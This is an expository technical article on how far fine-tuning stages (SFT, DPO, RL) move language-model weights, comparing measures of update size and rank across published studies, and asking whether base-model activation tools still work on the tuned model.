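# How far fine-tuning moves a language model's weights, and whether its activations stay comparable with the base model's

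## Base model, tuned model and the update between them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions, declines certain requests or works through mathematics problems. It changes the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network, and therefore its activations, which are the vectors the network computes while processing text. Researchers who study activations would like to assume that a direction with a known meaning before fine-tuning has the same meaning afterward. Whether they can depends on how far, and in what way, fine-tuning moved the weights.

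### Weights and the residual stream

Most of a language model's weights are entries in matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another by multiplication, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the matrices are arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

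That vector runs through the whole stack. It begins as the embedding of a token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h(after layer) = h(before layer) + f(h(before layer))

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers that all add to the same vector of 4,096 numbers. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last state of the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

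Many interpretability tools read or change the residual stream. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a residual-stream vector. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the stream to change the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and expresses each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few of them.

### The training stages and ΔW

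Pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the computation, teaches the model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of example responses. Preference tuning then uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score responses as the human judges would, and the language model trains towards higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a scoring model. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

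"Base model" here means the model before a given stage and "tuned model" the model after it. The base model of an RL run is therefore usually a model that has already had SFT. For any weight matrix W, the update is the difference between the two:

ΔW = W(tuned) − W(base)

The update ΔW has the same shape as the weight matrix W, with one number for every weight. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restrict the form of ΔW, while LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources, restricts it to low rank from the start. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for expecting a modest update: fine-tuning typically involves far less computation than the pretraining that established the model's general knowledge.

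### Why separately trained models do not share coordinates

Two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights can end up with nearly the same behaviour and unrelated internals. This happens because many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function.

The simplest case is permutation. A feed-forward layer computes W₂φ(W₁x), where φ acts on each hidden neuron separately. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching two columns of W₂ reorders the neurons without changing the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists this symmetry along with others in attention, where the heads can be reordered and any invertible change of a head's internal coordinates cancels out. All three rearrange the inside of a layer and leave the residual stream unchanged.

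Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the entire residual stream without changing the model's output. Their method multiplies the embedding by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles), so that the stream starts as XQ instead of X. It multiplies every matrix that takes input from the stream by the inverse of Q, so that each layer's internal computation receives what it received before. It multiplies every matrix that adds to the stream by Q, so that the additions are in the rotated coordinates, and it undoes the rotation at the unembedding. The normalisation step between layers still works because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. (This holds for RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so Ashkboos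 and colleagues first move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.) *ARO* (2026) stresses that this couples the network tightly, because the same rotation has to appear in the embedding, every layer and the output head.

The theorem holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained 200-million-parameter model, and the loss changed by less than it does between random seeds. They were investigating why a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than the rest, which they tentatively attribute to the Adam optimiser, because it rescales the gradient coordinate by coordinate. Training therefore favours some arrangements over others, but this does not imply that two runs would put the same property on the same coordinate.

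Evidence suggests that separately trained models do not share the same internal coordinates. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and averaged their weights. They measured the loss barrier, which is the largest excess in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. The barrier was 4.35 with plain averaging, 1.58 after an alignment that only reorders coordinates, and 0.41 when the alignment could also rotate the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a similar pattern in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model. A sparse autoencoder from one copy reconstructs most of another copy's layers worse than a constant guess would, but a single fitted rotation repairs the reconstruction. The paper is a single-author preprint on very small models, and it also claims that the autoencoders' dictionary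 directions match closely across copies, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between them. Its more reliable finding is that reconstruction fails without alignment.

A tuned model starts as an exact copy of the base model, in the base model's coordinates, and there is some reason to expect training to preserve them. Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, though noise and Adam's rescaling can still cause some movement. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that training runs branching from the same partly trained network stay connected by a straight low-loss path. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) extended this to fine-tuned image models. Those that share pretrained weights stay close together in weight space and have similar features,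 unlike those that start from random weights. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), however, text models tuned from one pretrained network fell into a small set of separate low-loss regions. When the researchers tried to align the neurons within attention heads across those runs, the best alignment still needed no reordering, so the runs had reached different solutions in the same coordinates.

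A small update also cannot scramble all of the residual stream's coordinates, though it can completely scramble a few. A random rotation of a wide stream would change each matrix by about 1.4 times its own norm, and a relative change of 1% leaves room to turn the whole stream by only about 0.6 degrees. But if a matrix's weight is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, turning two of them by 90 degrees requires a relative change of only about 3%.

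### Three senses of "comparable"

Activation drift is the difference between the tuned and base models' residual-stream vectors at the same layer and position, on the same text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures the percentage change in the residual stream at an early, a middle and a late layer across successive checkpoints of one model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the drift over many texts and adds the average back into the tuned model as a steering vector. Subtracting the vectors makes sense only if they are comparable, and comparability involves three separate conditions.

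Two models have shared directions if a direction means the same thing in both. They have small drift if their vectors are close. They allow tool transfer if a probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder fitted on one works unchanged on the other.

Fine-tuning can move an activation far while the directions in the residual stream keep their meaning. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and in the base model the first coordinate measures how formal a text is and the second how strongly it reads as a question. Suppose also that a token has the vector (3, 1), and that fine-tuning adds 5 to the second coordinate everywhere, as it might if the tuned model treated all text as a user's request. The token's vector becomes (3, 6), a drift of 5, which is more than the length of the original vector. The first coordinate still gives the formality, and questions still score higher than statements on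 the second. A formality probe therefore transfers perfectly, but a question detector with its threshold at 2 now fires on this token and nearly every other until someone resets the threshold.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning rotates the plane by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The drift is about 4.5, smaller than before, but the first coordinate is now the question score with its sign reversed and the second is formality, so both tools give meaningless readings. Rotating back would recover everything, but someone has to know that a rotation took place and estimate it. This is the normal situation between separately trained models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had to fit a linear map with an offset between the streams of Pythia-70m and the wider Pythia-160m before probes from the smaller model worked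 on the larger one. With the map, those probes worked about as well as probes trained on the larger model. The hope is that a base model and its tuned version need no such map.

Fine-tuning can make activations drift without changing their directions. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found larger activations in the chat model, which amplifies representations the two models share.

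### The inference to be tested

The common argument is that fine-tuning moves the weights little, and therefore the activations stay comparable. It takes two steps.

When fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for a given input x changes by ΔWx. The effect on activations therefore depends on whether the model's actual inputs lie along the directions in which ΔW is strong. The changes also accumulate across layers, because each layer adds its altered output to the residual stream, which later layers, also altered, take as input.

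The second step goes from activations to meaning, and small drift in the activations does not guarantee that their meaning is preserved. For example, an activation vector might be (100, 1), where the first coordinate is large for every token and carries little information, as with the unusually large coordinates in real transformers. A move to (100, −1) is a drift of only 2%, but it reverses the sign of the only informative coordinate. Conversely, the first step can fail badly while the directions keep their meaning, as with the shifted question score.

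### Taking an update apart

Both steps depend on more than the size of ΔW, and singular value decomposition describes the other properties that matter. It splits any matrix into pieces, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and sends the result out along one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

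The matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) maps the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the perpendicular unit vector (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). These two vectors are W's input directions, the two axes are its output directions, and its singular values are 10 and 5. The rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is 2. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, is 10. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is √125, or about 11.2, which also equals the square root of 10² + 5². The stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is 1.25, which is close to 1 because one direction dominates.

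The same quantities describe an update. Its relative size is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W, and people who say that fine-tuning changes little usually mean that this ratio is small. The ratio doesn't measure how concentrated the change is, so rank and stable rank have to be measured separately. For example, two updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can have equal Frobenius norms when one is confined to a single direction and the other is spread evenly over all 4,096. For an input along that single direction, the first update changes the output 64 times as much as the second.

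Two updates of the same size can also differ in whether they change a matrix's directions. Adding an update with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0) to the small matrix above raises its larger singular value from 10 to 11 and leaves every singular direction unchanged, so it only amplifies something the matrix already did. If the update instead has rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input that used to come out purely along the first axis comes out as (10, 1), which mixes two outputs that had been separate. Both updates have a Frobenius norm of 1 (about 9% of W's), have rank one, and change two of the four entries.

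An update's sparsity, the fraction of weights it leaves unchanged, is independent of its rank. An update that changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and nothing else has full rank, yet it leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged. Adding the same nonzero amount to every weight changes all 16.8 million of them, but the update has rank one. Measured sparsity also depends on the number format, since a low-precision format can round a small change away.

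## How large the update is

People who call a fine-tuning update small may be referring to the relative update size, the cosine between the base and fine-tuned weights, or a ratio of summed absolute differences. These measurements can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same pair of models, so a figure such as "2%" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

### Three measurements and how to convert them

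Let r be the relative update size, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W(base)‖. The weight cosine is the cosine of the angle between the base and tuned weights, with each set written as one long vector. It equals 1 when the tuned weights are a scaled copy of the base weights and is near 0 when the two are unrelated.

Suppose ΔW is orthogonal to W, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. The base weights, the update and the tuned weights then form a right-angled triangle with sides in the proportion 1 : r : √(1 + r²), and so

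cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An r of 0.098 gives a cosine of 0.995, and an r of 0.01 gives 0.99995. The cosine therefore changes very little when the update is small, and even a value of 0.99 corresponds to an r of about 14%. These figures assume that the update is orthogonal to the original weights. Without that assumption the cosine could not be much lower, because its minimum for an update of relative size r is √(1 − r²), which is also 0.995 when r is 0.098. It could be higher, since multiplying every weight by 1.1 is an update of 10% with a cosine of exactly 1.

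Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, use a third measurement, which they call the gap ratio:

gap ratio = Σ|W(tuned) − W(base)| / (Σ|W(tuned)| + Σ|W(base)|)

The denominator includes both models, so the result is about half what dividing by the base model alone would give. The gap ratio also sums absolute values, whereas r sums squares, so a few large changes affect the gap ratio much less than they affect r.

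Two updates can have the same r and nearly the same cosine but very different gap ratios. For example, in a matrix of 100 weights all equal to 0.02, raising half the weights by 10% and lowering the other half by 10% gives an r of 10%, a cosine of 0.995 and a gap ratio of 5%. Doubling one weight and leaving the other 99 unchanged also gives an r of 10% and a cosine of 0.995, but a gap ratio of only 0.5%.

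Doubling a gap ratio gives a first estimate of r. The doubled ratio equals r if the changes and the weights have distributions of the same shape, such as when both follow a bell curve. If a minority of large changes dominates the update, r is larger than the doubled ratio.

### Sizes in released models

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured r for thirteen pairs of released checkpoints, using the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embeddings. OLMo 2 1B is the most informative because its developers published the weights after every stage. SFT changed its weights by 9.8%, DPO by a further 0.4% and RL by 0.3%. The whole update from base to final model was the same size as the SFT update alone, to within 0.1 percentage points. We would expect this if the three updates are roughly orthogonal, since their combined size would then be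 √(9.8² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 9.81%.

The measured cosine between the OLMo SFT model and its base is 0.995, as the conversion predicts. Altaf traced that base to an earlier checkpoint that the developers had published on a side branch. The main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model has a cosine of 0.00 with the SFT model. Using it as the base would have given an r of roughly 140%, so it is worth computing the cosine first.

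The same study includes seven other pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned release, where the update combines all post-training stages. These updates range from 1.2% to 12.7%. Neither model family nor parameter count predicts the size of the update well. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B moved by 1.2% and Qwen2.5-0.5B by 7.8%.

Other measurements agree with this range. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (ICML 2026) covers eight configurations from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. The mean cosine was above 0.99 and the relative distance below 0.13, although post-training had altered every tensor. Wu and colleagues found a gap ratio of 0.004 for Qwen2.5-32B and either 0.016 or 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B (their paper gives both figures). Doubling these gives 0.8% and 3.2–3.6%.

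Reinforcement learning (RL) alone can move the weights much less. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with mid-training, a stage in which developers continue next-token prediction on a selected mixture of data before fine-tuning. The mixture held about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. In IBM's Granite-3.3 8B, mid-training changed the weights by 17.5% and the RL that followed changed them by 0.03%. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B, which replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba, a recurrent design, the figures were 11.2% and 0.03%.

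The smallest published values come from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a single-author book that reports RL runs on one or a few GPUs. It lists the overall change in a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full fine-tuning as 0.001010%. The same table lists 0.001063 for the feed-forward matrices and 0.001140 for attention, with no percent sign. These matrices hold nearly all the weights, so the overall change cannot be a hundred times smaller than both. The units are therefore inconsistent, and the update was either about 0.001% or about 0.1%.

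| Model | Stage | Metric | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | SFT | r | 9.8% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | r | 0.4% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B | RL | r | 0.3% | Altaf |
| SmolLM2 135M, 360M, 1.7B | all post-training | r | 8.1%, 7.6%, 6.2% | Altaf |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B | all post-training | r | 7.8%, 1.2% | Altaf |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 8B | all post-training | r | 12.7%, 8.4% | Altaf |
| Eight configurations, four families | all post-training | cosine; r | above 0.99; below 13% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure* |
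| Llama-3.1-8B | all post-training | gap ratio | 0.016 or 0.018 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | all post-training | gap ratio | 0.004 | Wu and colleagues |
| Granite-3.3 8B | mid-training; RL | r | 17.5%; 0.03% | Runwal and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H 8B | mid-training; RL | r | 11.2%; 0.03% | Runwal and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | RL, full fine-tuning | r | 0.001% or 0.1% | Verma |
| Qwen3-32B | RL with LoRA | r | 0.0001% or 0.01% | Verma |

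Ordinary post-training that includes SFT thus moves the weights by somewhere between 1% and 13%, while DPO or RL by itself stays under half a percent in these models. (Specialist models that had much longer further training, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, moved far more.)

### What the optimiser predicts

Much of this pattern follows from the optimiser. Nearly all language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. At each step it moves the weight by

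η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

where η is the learning rate. The scale of the gradient cancels out of this fraction, so multiplying the loss by 100 would leave the steps almost unchanged. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore set the size of the update to a first approximation.

If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, the fraction is close to 1. The weight then moves by η at each step and by ηT after T steps, which is roughly the farthest it can go. In practice, the gradient comes from a small batch of text and is mostly noise, so its sign keeps flipping. Gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in the running average, which makes each step smaller than η. But each gradient also influences later steps, and its contributions add up to a movement of about η. The weight therefore follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the start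 after T steps is about η√T.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is common in RL, 1,000 steps in the same direction move a weight of 0.02 by 0.001, or 5% of its value. If the steps behave like a random walk instead, the weight moves by about 0.00003, or 0.16%.

Altaf's own training runs provide a test of which case is closer to the truth. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose attention and feed-forward matrices hold about 358 million weights, and reported the Frobenius norm of each complete update. His SFT run took 1,840 steps at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and produced a norm of 10.4, or a typical change of 0.00055 per weight. Given the run's cosine learning-rate decay, steady movement would have produced a change of about 0.018 per weight, and a random walk about 0.00053. The random-walk estimate is within 5% of the measured change, while the steady-movement estimate is more than 30 times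 too large.

The same calculation works for most of his other runs on this model:

| Run | Peak learning rate | Steps | Random-walk estimate of ‖ΔW‖ | Measured ‖ΔW‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Python code, short run | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Python code, long run | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
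| Wikipedia text with shuffled words | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,920 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| DPO, starting from the SFT model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 570 | 1.4 | 1.37 |

The estimate is less accurate for some models. The same SFT recipe moved SmolLM2-360M's weights by 14.9, about 1.6 times the estimate, as would happen if its gradients pointed in similar directions somewhat more often. So η√T gives the right order of magnitude, but an individual model can differ from it by half or more.

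A model can learn even when the total size of its weight update grows like a random walk. The weights can move steadily along a few directions throughout training while noise spread over hundreds of millions of weights accounts for most of the update's norm.

The estimate also helps resolve the conflicting units in Verma's book. For 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it gives a change of about 0.07% for a weight of 0.02. An ordinary RL run would therefore produce an overall change of about 0.1%, whereas a change of 0.001% would require a learning rate near 10⁻⁸, far below normal practice. The percent sign in "0.001%" is probably a mistake. The book's sevenfold difference in update size between full fine-tuning and LoRA is still weak evidence about LoRA itself, because the LoRA run trained a model more than twice as large for half as many steps.

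### Training objective or training settings

Developers usually use lower learning rates for preference tuning and RL than for SFT, and often fewer steps. Either difference would shrink the update whatever the objective, so the OLMo figures alone don't show that preference tuning and RL inherently change the weights less than SFT does.

In the table above, the DPO run's update is 7.6 times smaller than that of the SFT run on the same model, but the DPO run also used a quarter of the learning rate and less than a third of the steps. Scaling the SFT update in proportion to the learning rate and the square root of the number of steps gives 1.45 for the DPO run, against the measured 1.37. These settings therefore account for nearly all of the difference, and the objective for perhaps 5%.

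Altaf then repeated the DPO run with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the original data favoured the preferred response 65% of the time (74% with a second random seed), while the control favoured it 51% of the time, about chance. Both updates had a norm of 1.37. This is one small model with fairly weak preference learning, but it shows clearly that the size of an update need not depend on what the model has learned.

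The choice of data has a modest effect on the size of the update. Among the runs with between 1,820 and 1,920 steps, the norm ranges from 10.1 for code to 12.3 for shuffled words, a difference of about a fifth. Runwal and colleagues found even less variation when they mid-trained Granite with and without science data, which produced updates of 17.5% and 17.7%. The two updates pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine of 0.52. After RL, the version trained on science data scored 52.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other scored 35.5.

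Runwal and colleagues also ran RL directly on the base models, without mid-training. The weights moved a similar distance to those of the mid-trained models (in Granite, 0.04% compared with 0.03%). But in most models, RL was much less effective this way. Runwal and colleagues treat the similar size as an intrinsic property of RL. A simpler explanation is that similar optimiser settings produced similar distances.

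*Scalpel vs. Hammer* provides some evidence on the other side. Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained one model on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and SFT still produced the larger updates at similar hyperparameters. One plausible reason is that GRPO samples several attempts at each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average, so a problem on which every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, contributes no learning signal. Many RL recipes also penalise the model for straying from its starting point. Both would reduce movement at a given learning rate, but part of the difference could also come from the hyperparameters, since they were only similar.

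The training objective may affect a model's predictions more than it affects how far the weights move. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model by giving both the same text and measuring how far their next-token probabilities differed. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of token positions after one RL recipe, and at more than 98% after a more constrained one. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions.

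On balance, the size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training, and less on the objective and the data. An unusually small RL update is therefore no reason to expect a small update from a long RL run at a higher learning rate.

### When the weights move, and which ones

Runwal and colleagues saved checkpoints through 960 steps of RL and measured each one's distance from the starting weights. Most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps, and the distance grew more slowly after that. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had reached 80% of their final distance from the starting weights by step 400. The distance grew in nearly the same way whether RL started from a base model or a mid-trained one.

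The paper describes RL as front-loaded, and benchmark scores also rose fastest early on. Some of this front-loading would appear in any noisy training run, because distance on a random walk grows with the square root of time. At a constant learning rate, a random walk covers 65% of its final distance by step 400 of 960, and with a cosine decay it covers about 92%. The measured figure of 80% lies between the two, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't show that the useful learning finished early. In practice, a checkpoint from the middle of a run has already moved most of the final distance from the starting weights, and halving the length of a run reduces the update by much less than half.

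In studies of RL, attention matrices change somewhat more than feed-forward ones in relative terms, but the studies differ on which attention matrices change most. An attention layer has query and key matrices, which determine which earlier positions the model reads from, and value and output matrices, which determine what it copies from them. Rajani and colleagues found that both SFT and RL changed the query and key matrices most. Runwal and colleagues found that RL changed the value and output matrices most, with between 5.6% and 8.5% of their weights moving by more than 1% of their own value. The two studies used different models, and Runwal and colleagues counted weights that passed a relative threshold, which favours matrices with many entries near zero. The difference matters for comparability because changes to the query and key matrices redirect attention, while changes to the value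 and output matrices alter what the layer writes into the residual stream.

SFT also changed the feed-forward matrices of the middle layers more than RL did. Rajani and colleagues suspected that this was why SFT lowered the model's scores on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, and they tested the idea by freezing parts of the model during training. The results were inconclusive, because GPQA-Diamond scores improved but other benchmark scores got worse.

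Rankings of this kind partly reflect the scale of the weights. Adam moves every weight by a similar absolute amount, so relative change is greatest where the base weights are smallest. In Verma's full fine-tune, the relative change was about 200 times smaller in the normalisation weights, which are typically around 1, than in the feed-forward weights, which are typically a few hundredths. Rounding in bf16 probably also suppressed some of the movement. The embeddings moved about a quarter as much as the feed-forward matrices, and they did not move in the LoRA run because LoRA was applied only to matrices inside the layers.

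### Whether a few percent is negligible

One way to judge these sizes is to test how interchangeable the base and tuned weights are. Wu and colleagues did a version of this by fine-tuning the base model on 2,000 examples and adding the resulting update to the instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on those examples. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the average benchmark score from 68.0 to 69.4, whereas fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model directly lowered it to 65.7. In larger and older models, the advantage over direct tuning was often only a few tenths of a point. Still, the transferred update worked, so post-training had left the two models similar enough for the same change to be useful in both.

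*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure* reports a more demanding test, in which several variants of a model save memory by sharing blocks of weights that are nearly the same. Five of the eight configurations kept at least 94% of their original quality on standard benchmarks. The other three fell below 94%, even though the weights differed by less than 13% on average, so some of the small differences were needed to preserve quality.

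Much smaller updates can also have large effects. Full fine-tuning with RL changed the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model in Verma's book by at most about 0.1%. When the model was allowed to reason at length, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 46% before training to 22% after. A LoRA run on a model of the same size left the score unchanged. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embedding and output layers, which LoRA could not alter, but he ran no experiment that changed only those layers.

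## How many directions the update uses

A fine-tuning update of a given size can act along a handful of directions or thousands. Published accounts of how many it uses seem to conflict, mostly because they use "rank" for several different quantities. Work on efficient fine-tuning often describes the update as low-rank, while studies that computed the singular values of real updates found that the updates were nearly full-rank.

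### Where the low-rank idea came from

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few adjustable numbers are enough to fine-tune a language model. They left the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed, trained a short list z of d numbers, and used a fixed random projection P to turn that list into a change to every weight:

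θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Every number in the list starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. They tried values of d from 10 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. This value is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model.

The intrinsic dimension, meaning the smallest number of trained values needed to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's performance, was tiny compared with the number of weights. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 values for MRPC, a set of roughly 3,700 sentence pairs in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. Intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to have lower values. The 90%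 threshold is fairly lenient, though, because about two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" already reaches most of the required accuracy.

This experiment shows that training confined to a small subspace can find a good solution there. It doesn't show that ordinary training, which is free to leave the subspace, would stay in it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes how people came to read the result as a hypothesis that the update learned in fine-tuning has a low intrinsic rank, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

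Intrinsic dimension is also different from matrix rank. The random projection turns each of the 207 numbers into a random change to every entry of every weight matrix, so even with d = 1, the update to each matrix would almost certainly have full rank. The updates therefore had very few free parameters but many singular directions. LoRA instead limits the rank of the update to each matrix. The experiment helped motivate that restriction but did not test it.

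### Five measures of rank

The rank of an update is at most the length of the matrix's shorter side. Even slight noise makes every singular value nonzero, which raises the rank to this maximum, so researchers use measures that account for the sizes of the singular values. Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. The energy of a direction is its squared singular value, and its share of the total energy is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσ². One measure uses the unsquared share, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ.

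The table shows five measures of a 100-by-100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The last column gives approximate values for a matrix of the same shape with independent random entries.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 | 99 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 88 | 80 |
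| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 3.9 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2.0 | 25 |

In the example, the top direction has energy 100 and the other 99 have energy 1 each, so the total is 199 and the top direction holds just over half of it. Reaching 90% of the total, or 179.1, requires the top direction and 80 of the others, so the energy rank is 81. The participation ratio is 199² / (10,000 + 99), or about 3.9, and the stable rank is 199 / 100, or 1.99.

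All five numbers are correct descriptions of the matrix. It has a hundred directions that are not negligible, and one that dominates. The measures differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions. The participation ratio and the stable rank belong to one family,

R(α) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

with α = 2 for the participation ratio and α going to infinity for the stable rank. At α = 0 the formula counts the nonzero singular values, and the threshold count is a practical version of that. For any matrix, R(α) can only fall or stay level as α rises. A stable rank below the threshold count is therefore true of every matrix and tells us nothing about fine-tuning.

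The comparison with noise is more informative, but the choice of measure can reverse the result. The example is more spread out than noise when measured by entropy effective rank or energy rank, but about twelve times more concentrated when measured by stable rank.

### The evidence for nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, computed the rank of the update in four released models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean rank was 99.8% of the maximum in Tulu 8B after DPO, 99.2% in a Llama-3 8B model after KTO (another preference-tuning method), 99.4% in DeepSeek Math 7B after GRPO, and 99.5% in Eurus 7B after PRIME (an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps). Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that RL changes a minority of the weights, but that the changes span almost everything the matrices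 can represent.

The percentages are less informative than they look. The paper gives no tolerance for counting a singular value as zero. In 32-bit precision, common numerical software by default counts every singular value of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix that is above about 0.05% of the largest, so almost any disturbance adds to the count. Changing one weight in five at scattered positions gives a full-rank update even if a few directions hold most of its energy. These models are also stored in bf16, and rounding alone can turn a rank-one update into a full-rank one.

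Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, used the more demanding 90% energy rank. They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, updating all the weights, and analysed eight checkpoints. The update to layer 26's 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix needed more than 1,500 directions to reach 90% of its energy. Even the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, had energy ranks 10 to 100 times larger than the ranks people usually choose for LoRA. The rank grew with training, and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices and in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

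A random matrix of that shape needs about 2,090 directions to reach 90% of its energy, so noise would also need more than 1,500. Biderman and colleagues remark that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum similar to the one they found after fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues also say that a high-rank update doesn't rule out a low-rank solution to the same task. Their LoRA runs support this for instruction tuning on code, where a model with a rank-256 update scored 0.498 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, against 0.497 for full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining on code, rank 256 scored lower than full fine-tuning, at 0.224 against 0.263. Some tasks therefore have good solutions of much lower rank than the one ordinary training finds, as the intrinsic-dimension result would suggest, though 256 is not a very low rank. The singular-value analysis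 covered only continued pretraining, and they leave open whether instruction tuning gives a lower-rank update.

### Comparing the update with noise

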